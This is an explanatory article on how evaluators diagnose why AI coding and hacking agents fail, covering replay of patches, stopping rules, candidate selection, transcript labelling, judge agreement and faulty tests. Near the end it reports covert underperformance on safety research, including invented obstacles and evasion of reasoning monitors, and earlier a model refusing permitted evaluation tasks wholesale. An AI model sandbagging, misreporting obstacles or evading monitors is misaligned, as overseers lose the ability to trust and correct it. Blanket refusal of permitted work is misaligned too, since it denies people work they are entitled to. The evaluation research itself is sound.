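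Many of the runs existed only as a record of the agent's commands. For these, the researchers restored the project to its starting state and reran the commands in order, without calling the model. They saved the patch after each command and ran the hidden tests on every distinct version. In newer runs, they saved the patches while the agent was working.

An evaluator can use these graded versions to work out what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier. Yang and colleagues prove that the answer is exact if the record preserves every patch and everything the agent saw, and if the stopping rule uses only what the agent had seen by that point and does not affect the run before ending it. Under these conditions, the agent receives the same inputs with or without the rule until it stops, so it has the same chance of taking each action.

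A harness that ends the run when the agent's own tests pass meets these conditions. Telling the agent to stop when its tests pass does not, because the agent reads that instruction at the start and may work differently throughout the run. Testing the instruction therefore requires new runs.

In 4,009 of 4,012 runs, the final patch from the replay or the saved copies matched the one on record. The researchers left out the other three. A matching final patch doesn't guarantee that every earlier version matched, since a command that depends on timing or random numbers might have produced a different file partway through.

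Replay also needs far fewer tasks than new runs because both outcomes come from the same run and can differ only if the patch changed after the stopping point. Detecting a two-point change in the success rate would take 56 tasks with replay and about 1,200 with new runs, more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

### What later work repairs and breaks

One rule that the researchers tested submits the patch as soon as the agent's own tests have passed twice without any change to the patch in between. For each run, the effect of the rule is the result at the stopping point minus the result at the end. That difference is zero if the rule never takes effect, and also if the patch stays the same afterwards. Averaged over all runs, the change in the success rate is therefore

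ΔQ = −r · u · δ

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the patch would later have changed, and *δ* is the net repair per change. To find *δ*, the evaluator counts the changed patches that went from wrong to right, subtracts those that went from right to wrong, and divides by the number of changed patches.

With Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the rule stopped 88% of runs, the patch would later have changed in 40% of those, and the success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points. The net repair was therefore

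δ = 0.028 / (0.88 × 0.40) ≈ 0.08

or about 8 more correct patches for every 100 that changed. In 386 runs, the rule stopped about 340. The patch would have changed in about 136 of these, with a net gain of about 11 solved tasks. The rule would have given up those 11 tasks and saved 54% of the cost.

In mini-SWE-agent, later changes by the same model helped about as much, with a net repair of 0.07. But the patch changed after only 10% of the stops, so the rule lowered success by 0.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's later changes broke more patches than they fixed (a net repair of −0.18), and stopping it early raised success by 0.9 points.

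An agent can lose some correct answers even when its later edits fix more patches than they break. Between the first time SWE-agent's own tests passed and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became right and 3 right ones became wrong. Those three runs were submission failures, and they make up about 3% of the roughly 92 runs that failed.

### How often agents lose a correct answer

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) graded every distinct patch produced by five models, including two commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Among runs that reached a correct patch, the agent's first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In the main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch, and the agent used most of these steps to test and read more code.

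Of the runs that reached a correct patch, only 1% to 8% ended with a wrong one because this extra work broke it. Those percentages leave out runs that never reached a correct patch, so the last column of the table below uses the published rates to estimate the share of all failures that were submission failures.

| Model | Benchmark | Solved | Correct patch lost, among runs that reached one | Correct patch lost, among all failures |
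|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | 43.8% | 1% | about 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Multilingual | 22.3% | 8% | about 2% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 56.0% | 5% | about 7% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 48.0% | 8% | about 8% |

These two models therefore never produced a correct patch in more than 90% of their failures. GPT-6 Luna lost the correct patch in 4% of the runs where it had found one, which is within the same range.

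In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers the agent had found and then lost, using 914 failures in which SWE-agent edited the right functions but produced a wrong patch. In 97 of them, an earlier edit shared more than half of its text with the reference solution before the agent overwrote or corrupted it. Only five of these earlier edits were identical to the reference, and all five passed the hidden tests when the researchers submitted them again.

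As a count of submission failures, 97 is probably too high because a patch can share half its text with the reference and still be wrong. Five is probably too low because a correct patch can look quite different from the reference. Running the tests on every version avoids both problems.

*Coherence Collapse* also classifies 266 of the failures as confused thrashing, meaning that the agent edited the right file at least three times and none of those edits survived. These runs look wasteful, but the definition does not require any of the edits to have been correct.

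*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives a clearer example of a lost answer. Gemini 3 Flash reached a simple, correct fix for an issue in Django, a web framework, but then abandoned it. Three later edits trimmed the code it had added but never restored that fix, and the run ended with the issue unsolved.

A grading error can also make it look as if an agent lost a correct answer. Yang and colleagues at first graded patches without staged changes, which are edits the agent has marked for its next save in the version-control tool git. If an agent staged its edits near the end, its final patch could look empty, as if it had thrown away a correct answer. On one set of tasks, handing in the last version that had passed the agent's own tests seemed to raise success by 3.2 points, but the gain fell to zero once the researchers corrected the error.

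### When the limit arrives before the submission

An agent can also run out of budget before submitting a correct answer that is already in its files. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the evaluator's rules.

Many evaluators grade whatever work exists when the agent reaches its limit. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation, a model that exceeds its token limit must submit its current work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) allows 50 minutes and grades the patch that exists at the deadline. SWE-agent automatically submits existing edits when a run exceeds its cost limit, according to *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026). *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), in which a second model advises the coding agent, uses the opposite rule. Once the agent has used 100 of its 150 steps, the adviser's instructions state that unsubmitted work will be "permanently lost" at the limit.

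Bhatti and Vaddina compared the two rules with a limit of 30 steps. In one harness, MiniMax-M3 scored 3% when it had to submit its work and 58% when they graded its unfinished work. GPT-5.4-mini scored 35% and 39%, so the choice of rule reverses the ranking of the two models. If both scores come from the same runs, MiniMax-M3 had done correct work in more than half of the runs it failed when it had to submit. The same was true of about 6% of GPT-5.4-mini's failures.

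Both scores can be right, because they matter to different users. The lower score is relevant to a company that lets an agent work overnight and automatically uses whatever it submits. With MiniMax-M3 and a 30-step limit, that company would get a correct patch for 3% of its tasks. A developer who opens the agent's folder after the run ends would find a correct patch for 58% of the tasks. They would still have to work out which patches are correct, since the other 42% are wrong and none of them comes with a statement that the work is finished.

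Anyone assessing the model's ability should also look at the higher score, because adding automatic submission to a harness is easy. The lower score is still useful evidence of how well the agent manages its steps, if it knew the step limit and the submission rule. An agent that expects the evaluator to grade its folder has no reason to stop and submit. If nobody told the agent about the limit, an evaluator can hardly blame it for being partway through a check at step 30.

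Yang and colleagues found a smaller difference between the rules when they used a published method to cap Qwen3.6-27B's runs. The method sets the cap at the length that three quarters of the model's unrestricted runs stay within. Ending the longer runs without a submission lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Submitting the current patch at the cap lowered it by at most 4.3 points and saved the same amount of money.

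Grading the work at the limit can also miss a correct answer. In 31% of the runs where Laguna-XS.2 reached a correct patch on the multilingual benchmark, it later broke the patch and then repaired it. If it had hit the limit before making the repair, the evaluator would have graded the broken version, and only the saved history would show that a correct one had existed.

### Producing a correct program and choosing it

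Some systems write thousands of candidate answers but can submit only a few. They may fail because no candidate is correct or because they submit the wrong ones. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI measured both kinds of failure at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

The contest had six problems worth 600 points in total. Each problem was divided into subtasks, and contestants kept their best score on each subtask across all their submissions. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training for programming. Like the human contestants, it had ten hours and could submit 50 programs per problem, but it generated 10,000 candidates for each problem.

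| How o1-ioi's submissions were chosen | Submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 156 |
| With OpenAI's selection method | 50 | 213 |
| No selection needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi near the middle of the human contestants, while 362.14 would have been just enough for a gold medal. The model had therefore written programs worth 149 points more than it earned in the contest, and it lost those points because the right programs were not among the 50 submitted.

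The system used an elaborate procedure to choose among the candidates. For each subtask, the model wrote programs that generated random test inputs and programs that checked whether those inputs were valid. The system ran every candidate on 256 inputs and grouped the candidates that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failing tests. It submitted the best candidate from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask and rotating through the rest. After the contest's judge confirmed that a subtask was solved, the system stopped submitting for it and used the solution to filter candidates for harder subtasks that included the solved one.

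This method scored 57 points more than random choice, a little more than a quarter of the 206-point gap between random choice and submitting everything. But people designed it and tuned its penalties on problems from earlier years, so part of the skill in choosing came from the harness.

The score with 10,000 submissions measures something close to pass@k with a very large *k*, because the judge picks out the correct programs. It shows that o1-ioi could produce correct programs, but not that it could have won the medal by using its 50 submissions better, since nobody had found a way to identify the right candidates in advance.

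OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions. OpenAI generated 1,024 candidates per problem and submitted the 50 that took the model the most computation. During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution. This check emerged during training without OpenAI designing it. The model was thus doing some of the selection that the harness had done before. However, o3 was probably also better at writing correct programs, so the higher score doesn't show how much the checking contributed.

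Later systems still relied on a harness to choose among candidate programs. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports reaching a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems by grouping, ranking and rotating candidates from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 points, also enough for gold, using up to 50 rounds per subtask. In each round the model wrote 40 candidates after seeing the judge's verdicts on earlier submissions. Because those verdicts helped it both write better programs and choose between them, the score doesn't show how much each skill contributed.

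The penalty for a wrong submission also affects how much choosing the right program matters. At the IOI, a wrong program only uses up one of the contestant's 50 tries. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each wrong submission before a correct one adds 20 minutes to the team's time, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). An agent that can write correct programs but can't recognise them would do worse under the second rule.

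### Whether the agent could have known

The agent had to judge its work from its own tests and its reading of the task, because only the evaluator has seen the results of the hidden tests. So when an evaluator finds a correct version in the agent's history, the agent may not have known that version was correct, and discarding it was not necessarily careless.

When the agent's own tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked it whether it would submit now. It said yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, the patch was already correct. The agent mostly ignored the question and went on to its next check, so it may have carried on more out of a habit of testing than out of a belief that the patch was wrong.

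A separate judge did respond to the question and was also too cautious. The judge was the same model in a fresh conversation, shown only the issue, the patch and the test output. It asked for more work on 160 of the 272 patches that already passed the hidden tests.

Some caution was reasonable, because the agent's own tests were weak evidence that a patch was correct. When those tests passed, the hidden tests still failed in about 30% of runs. Agents often ran the file that the benchmark adds its hidden tests to for grading, and even in those runs, 28% of the patches were wrong.

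The researchers also tried training the model to stop at better moments. In one experiment with SWE-agent, they used the hidden tests to label the first moment at which the agent's own tests passed on a correct patch. Stopping at such moments in the evaluation runs would have raised success by 0.6 percentage points, but stopping where the trained model chose lowered it by 3.9 points. The model had learned to stop early, but not to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Recognising a correct patch therefore looks like an ability this model lacks, though the experiment was small and a stronger model might find clues that this one missed.

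A submission failure is better evidence of poor strategy if the agent had a reason to prefer the earlier version. Suppose its tests passed on one patch, but it then changed the patch and the tests never passed again. Submitting the earlier patch would have been sensible, even without knowledge of the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues applied this rule to finished runs. It raised success by 0.3 points for Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent and by the same amount in new runs with mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was 2.6 points, equal to about a tenth of the model's failures.

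*Coherence Collapse* supports the same conclusion. The researchers could recover all five lost patches because they used the reference solution to identify which version to restore. When they relied on agreement among parallel attempts instead, GPT-5's success rose by 3.0 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The number of candidates matters too. In the password example, the agent's script printed several candidates, few enough to try each one before submitting. If the script had printed ten million, finding the right password among them would be weak evidence of the agent's ability, because even a poor script could produce a list that long.

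### Correct by the tests, and never correct at all

Hidden tests can also pass work that a user would reject. METR (2026) had maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review patches written by agents, and reports that the maintainers would not merge many of the patches that passed the tests. In an earlier study of 18 real tasks, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality.

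An agent that spends 20 more steps tidying its code and adding tests after its first passing version gains nothing on the benchmark, but it may turn a patch that maintainers would reject into one they would accept. Some of the work that looks wasteful in *Termination Lag* may be of this kind. An agent that drops a version that passed the hidden tests may also have had a good reason that the tests don't cover.

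Errors in the tests also limit what we can conclude from small differences. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the tests' errors. Many effects of stopping early are only one or two percentage points. Replay removes random variation between separate runs from such comparisons, but it doesn't correct a test that accepts wrong patches.

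In most failures, step-by-step grading finds no correct version. This rules out only the explanation that the agent wrote a complete solution and then lost it.

The method also checks only what the agent wrote to its files. An agent may describe the right fix in its reasoning but never make the edit. *Coherence Collapse* puts 16 of its 914 failures in a category for agents that understood the problem but made no edit. If a repair requires changes in two places, an agent may also make the first change, undo it and then make the second. It has then written every part of the answer, but each saved version will fail the tests.

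## Can transcripts show the cause, and rule out faulty tests and unwillingness?

Saved files show what an agent had written when it failed. The transcript adds the instructions, the model's commentary, its tool calls and their results. A reader can often find a mistake in the transcript, but that mistake may not have caused the failure. The test may also have been faulty, or the agent may not have been trying to pass.

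### What a label records

Because transcripts are long, evaluators usually have people or a language model label each failed run from a fixed list. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses ten labels, including "premature termination", which means the agent stopped before completing the task. This label does not show why the agent stopped. It would apply equally to an agent that had run out of ideas, one that wrongly thought it had finished and one that did not want to do the work.

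Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied another list, MAST, to 310 successful and failed runs in which agents investigated computer outages. More than 90% of successful runs by the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps, often for the same good reason that an engineer rechecks a reading to see whether a fix has worked. Someone who read only the failed runs might have blamed the repetition for the failures.

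Sebin and colleagues call a label "fatal" if it is much more common in failed runs than in successful ones. This comparison is better than counting labels in failed runs alone, but a difficult outage can cause both the labelled behaviour and the failure. Some labels also imply failure almost by definition, since an agent that stopped before the task was complete can hardly have succeeded. The categories are also loose, as the article lists incorrect verification both as a fatal flaw and as one from which agents recover.

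### AISI's 6,390 transcripts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied transcripts from its private hacking tasks, where nine models each made ten attempts at 71 tasks. The models came from two developers, which AISI calls A and B. Staff read a sample of failed runs, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, and then searched them for particular phrases and behaviours.

The worst fault concerned a model called B4. In about 30% of its transcripts, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed this into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These runs counted as failures, although the model had not attempted the task.

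It is hard to say how much this lowered B4's result. AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so refusals spread evenly across tasks would have made little difference. They would matter if B4 refused the same tasks every time. B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven of a set of ten tasks that no model solved, which is some sign of this. But B4 might have failed those seven anyway, since every other model did.

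Other models began working and then gave up. In between 20% and 60% of their messages on the unsolved tasks, B1, B2 and B3 declared the task impossible as described, asked for more information or told the user what to do. Model A1 wrote a long farewell to "My dearest friend", explaining that it could not continue without certain program files. That message looks like resignation, but an evaluator can also check whether the files were missing, which would mean the test was broken, or whether the agent had overlooked them.

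The harness also caused problems. It expected a tool call in every message, but three models made one in fewer than 75% of their messages, and the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports a rate below 50% for two models. Whenever a message lacked one, the harness inserted a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the model's context. Two other models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to high.

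To measure how often models gave up, AISI had GPT-4.1 read messages one at a time and report whether each contained a given statement. GPT-4.1 did not see the tool calls or the models' hidden reasoning, and staff only spot-checked its output. It could detect when a model's message expressed giving up, but could not tell whether the model had good reason to. AISI says its data do not show whether the models would have solved more tasks without these faults.

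AISI suggests looking for "spurious failures", which would disappear with slightly more effort to bring out the model's ability. METR made a similar distinction in 2024, when it sorted GPT-4o's failures into spurious and real ones. To call a failure spurious is to predict that the model would succeed under other conditions, so someone reading the transcript can only propose it, and a rescue test has to confirm it.

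### How a run ended and where it went wrong

In *DevicesWorld*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) distinguished how each failed run ended from where it first went wrong. They tested five agents on tasks spread across phones, desktop computers and a simulated smart home, with a limit of 50 steps. The best agent completed 12.5% of the tasks. In 41.7% of failed runs the agent ran out of steps, and in the other 58.3% it wrongly declared the task complete. The researchers then looked for the earliest major mistake that dominated the rest of each failed run.

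| How the run ended | Main mistake | Share of runs with this ending |
|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | Did not obtain information it needed | 44.6% |
| Budget exhausted | Had the information but could not complete the operation | 34.9% |
| Budget exhausted | Did not recover from an explicit error | 20.5% |
| Declared complete | Produced a result with the wrong content or settings | 45.1% |
| Declared complete | Left conditions unmet on several devices | 25.7% |
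| Declared complete | Skipped a part, used the wrong device or did not check that the result was saved | 29.2% |

In one task, an agent read a policy and a spreadsheet on the desktop but could not find the right time in the phone's calendar, and it never started on the file it was supposed to update. Another agent might know exactly what to write in a note but get stuck in the dialog for creating it. Both would run out of steps, as would an agent whose phone commands kept timing out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such timeouts may come from the testing software.

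The researchers conclude that agents exhausted the budget because they monitored their progress badly and did not change strategy, and that the tasks did not necessarily need more steps. The transcripts show agents repeating searches that had returned nothing. However, every agent had the same budget and nobody made the stuck agents change strategy, so these runs cannot show that a different strategy would have worked.

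### How far to trust a judge

Evaluators often report how well two sets of labels agree, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here *P_o* is the share of cases on which the labels agree, and *P_e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

A high kappa means little unless we know whose labels were compared. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.928 for a model that classified more than 3,600 failed runs. This figure measures how well the model agreed with itself when it labelled runs again, so a model that made the same mistakes every time would score 1. The researchers also checked the model against human judgment by reviewing random samples and revising its instructions until they saw no systematic disagreement. This was a useful precaution, but it doesn't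 provide a figure for the model's accuracy.

A judge's agreement with people varies widely by label. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which looks for coding agents that overstep their permissions, one judge's kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading, 0.37 for breaches of instructions and about zero for two rare kinds of violation. When a label is rare, kappa can be near zero even if the judge and the person agree on most runs. Suppose each marks two runs out of 100, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of runs, although the judge found none of the cases the person found. They would be expected to agree on 96.08% by chance alone, so kappa is −0.02.

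People also disagree with each other. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts labelled the same runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's kappa against the expert majority ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. It was 0.71 on a label that required spotting invented values in long transcripts, although the experts' agreement with each other on that label was only 0.40. A majority vote evens out differences in how strict people are, so a judge can agree with the majority even when individual experts disagree. The cause labels in *R³-Bench* came from one reader per run, so agreement between readers can't be measured.

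Even perfect agreement on a label would not show that it identifies the cause of a failure. The tasks in HiL-Bench leave out information that the agent needs, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Trinh and colleagues report that in 45% of one category of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on database questions, the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That was nine of only 20 runs, and the agent had no way to ask for the missing information in them, so holding back the answer would not have solved the task. When the agent did have a tool for asking, the judge applied the same label to eight runs out of 20, and there it is better evidence of a missed opportunity.

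Comparing the model's results under different conditions shows more about the cause than the labels do. Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information at the start, but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It could evidently write most of the queries, and it failed many tasks because it did not get the information.

### Changing a step and rerunning

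A step caused a failure if the run would have gone differently had the agent acted differently at that step. Who&When, a collection of failed runs, uses this definition. Its human labellers marked the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. Nobody carried out the corrected runs, so the labellers had to imagine them.

Model judges rarely pick the step that people marked as the error. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14%. The human labels are part of the problem. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found the marked step uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the agent had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, and in seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the marked step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others.

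Bi and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting faults that made successful runs fail, so they knew the cause of each failure. They created 303 such runs, with ten kinds of fault in roughly equal numbers. A plain GPT-5.1 judge identified the right kind about 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers' system, which breaks the transcript into a structured record and checks for each kind of fault separately, reached 46%. Inserted faults may be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones, but a judge this inaccurate can't reliably identify why a single run failed.

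An evaluator can also test a suspected cause directly. Ma and colleagues had a model read a failed run and identify a step as the likely cause. They then edited the plan or instruction at that step, kept everything before it, and ran the agent three times from there. They counted the suspected cause as validated if at least two reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agent carried out the edit in at least two reruns but made little or no progress.

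Ninety-nine such tests on GAIA tasks validated 16% of the suspicions, partly validated 5% and refuted 21%. In one refuted case, the model had attributed an agent's failure to not finding a file that the agent had already opened. When told to open the file, the agent did so and still failed.

The remaining 58% were inconclusive, often because the agent could not follow the new instruction. One agent was supposed to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do so, so it scrolled down a single screen. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, the same method could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive. In those cases, a limitation of the software around the model was at least part of the cause.

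Like any rescue test, these tests can give a wrong result by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns the failure into a success. Suppose an agent would succeed 20% of the time if it continued from that step again. If five replacements are tried and none makes any difference, there is still a 67% chance that at least one run succeeds and the step is counted as responsible. Shah instead reruns the agent many times and measures how much a change shifts its success rate. The method correctly identified the responsible steps in artificial examples with a known cause.

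### When the test is at fault

A faulty test can make every agent look incapable, as a dispute over an Apple paper showed. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that success fell to zero beyond a certain size. In a reply written with Claude Opus, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that some of the puzzles had no solution and that some answers were too long for the output limit.

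Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were unsolvable. In one puzzle, the models had to take pairs of people across a river under rules about who could be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the test included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. The unsolvable cases do not explain all the failures, because models also struggled with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

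The objection that the answers were too long explains less of the failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of *N* disks from one of three pegs to another takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, over the 64,000 limit. But success had already collapsed by about ten disks, where the list would take only about 10,000 tokens.

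Lawsen also noted that models sometimes said they were cutting the list short, which is a decision about what to submit rather than an inability to find the next move. When asked, models could write a program that prints the moves, which shows that they knew the method but not that they could carry out a thousand moves without error. The Apple researchers had found that giving the models the method in the prompt did not prevent the collapse.

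*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests. Models still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks even when they could give the answer in stages, so the output limit was not the whole cause. On river crossings that had a solution, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs. Crossings of that size need a bigger boat, and with four seats a repeated pattern works for any number of pairs, so they are easier than they sound. The successes still show that the earlier failures on large crossings were not evidence of a limit on reasoning. Requiring a reference solution for every puzzle would have exposed the unsolvable crossings before any model was tested.

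A reference solution will not reveal every fault. A grader may reject a correct answer in another form or enforce a requirement missing from the instructions. To guard against such faults, Li and colleagues checked that the agent had access to everything needed for a task in *DevicesWorld*. For interactions that might behave differently at run time, they also tested that the grader accepted the intended result and rejected missing or incorrect ones.

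An agent's score can also change with the computer it runs on. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels, which is often more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. Extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures up to about three times the recommended level. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they could not solve before.

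These two effects lead to different conclusions. If a program crashes because the machine briefly runs short of memory, the failure is weak evidence about the agent. If an agent succeeds only with far more memory than the task specifies, it may be using a wasteful method that the usual limit rightly rules out. The Terminal-Bench team has since used Anthropic's approach for version 4.0 of the benchmark. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the output limit.

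### When the agent is unwilling

B4's refusals were easy to find because the model stated them openly. An agent can also do worse work without saying so. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

A single transcript of this kind proves little. Agents also discard correct work because they do not know it is correct, and an agent may believe in an obstacle that does not exist. Checking whether the obstacle was real can show that the agent's report was false, but not whether the agent knew it was false.

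OpenAI compared matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other. If both versions are equally difficult, missing ability cannot explain the gap, because the same model attempted both. A faulty grader would normally lower both scores. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, which makes it unlikely that the safety versions were harder.

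The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It argues that an open refusal would have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An open refusal would also have been easier for evaluators to interpret.

The comparison measures an average, so it cannot identify the runs in which the model held back. It also explains few of the failures. The model left about 90% of the items incomplete under the safety description and about 84% under the other, so the change of description accounts for only about one in fifteen of the items it missed on safety research. Other causes, including missing ability, must explain most of the rest.

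OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so a monitor's failure to flag anything is weak evidence that an agent was trying. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly in tests that instructed them to. It concludes that audits need methods beyond reading that reasoning. One such method is comparing results on matched tasks, which does not rely on the agent's explanations.

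### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an agent fails to find the password in a compiled program, and its transcript ends with "I could not recover the password". The table gives the expected result of each change if only one explanation were true. "Careless" means the agent could do the work but stopped early or did not check its answer.

| Change | Stuck agent | Careless agent | Unwilling agent | Broken test |
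|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a reference solution on the agent's machine, under its limits | Passes | Passes | Passes | Often fails |
| Tell the agent to continue and test each candidate password | Little change | Success rises | Little or no lasting change | No change |
| Explain how to reverse the scrambling routine | Success rises | May rise | Little change | No change |
| Describe the same work as serving a different purpose | Little change | Little change | Success may rise | No change |

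The evaluator should run the reference solution first, because the other rows mean little if the test is broken. Even if the reference solution passes, the grader may still be faulty, so the evaluator should also check by hand any answer the agent submitted. Each of the other changes requires several runs and an equal number of unchanged reruns for comparison.

A failure can have more than one cause. If an agent is stuck on the scrambling routine and also careless about testing its guesses, neither explaining the routine nor telling the agent to test would help much alone, and the evaluator would have to try both together. Unwillingness is the hardest cause to rule out. If the agent performs clearly better under one description of the same work than another, that is good evidence of unwillingness, but an agent that objects to the work itself, or recognises both versions as a test, may do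 equally badly under either.
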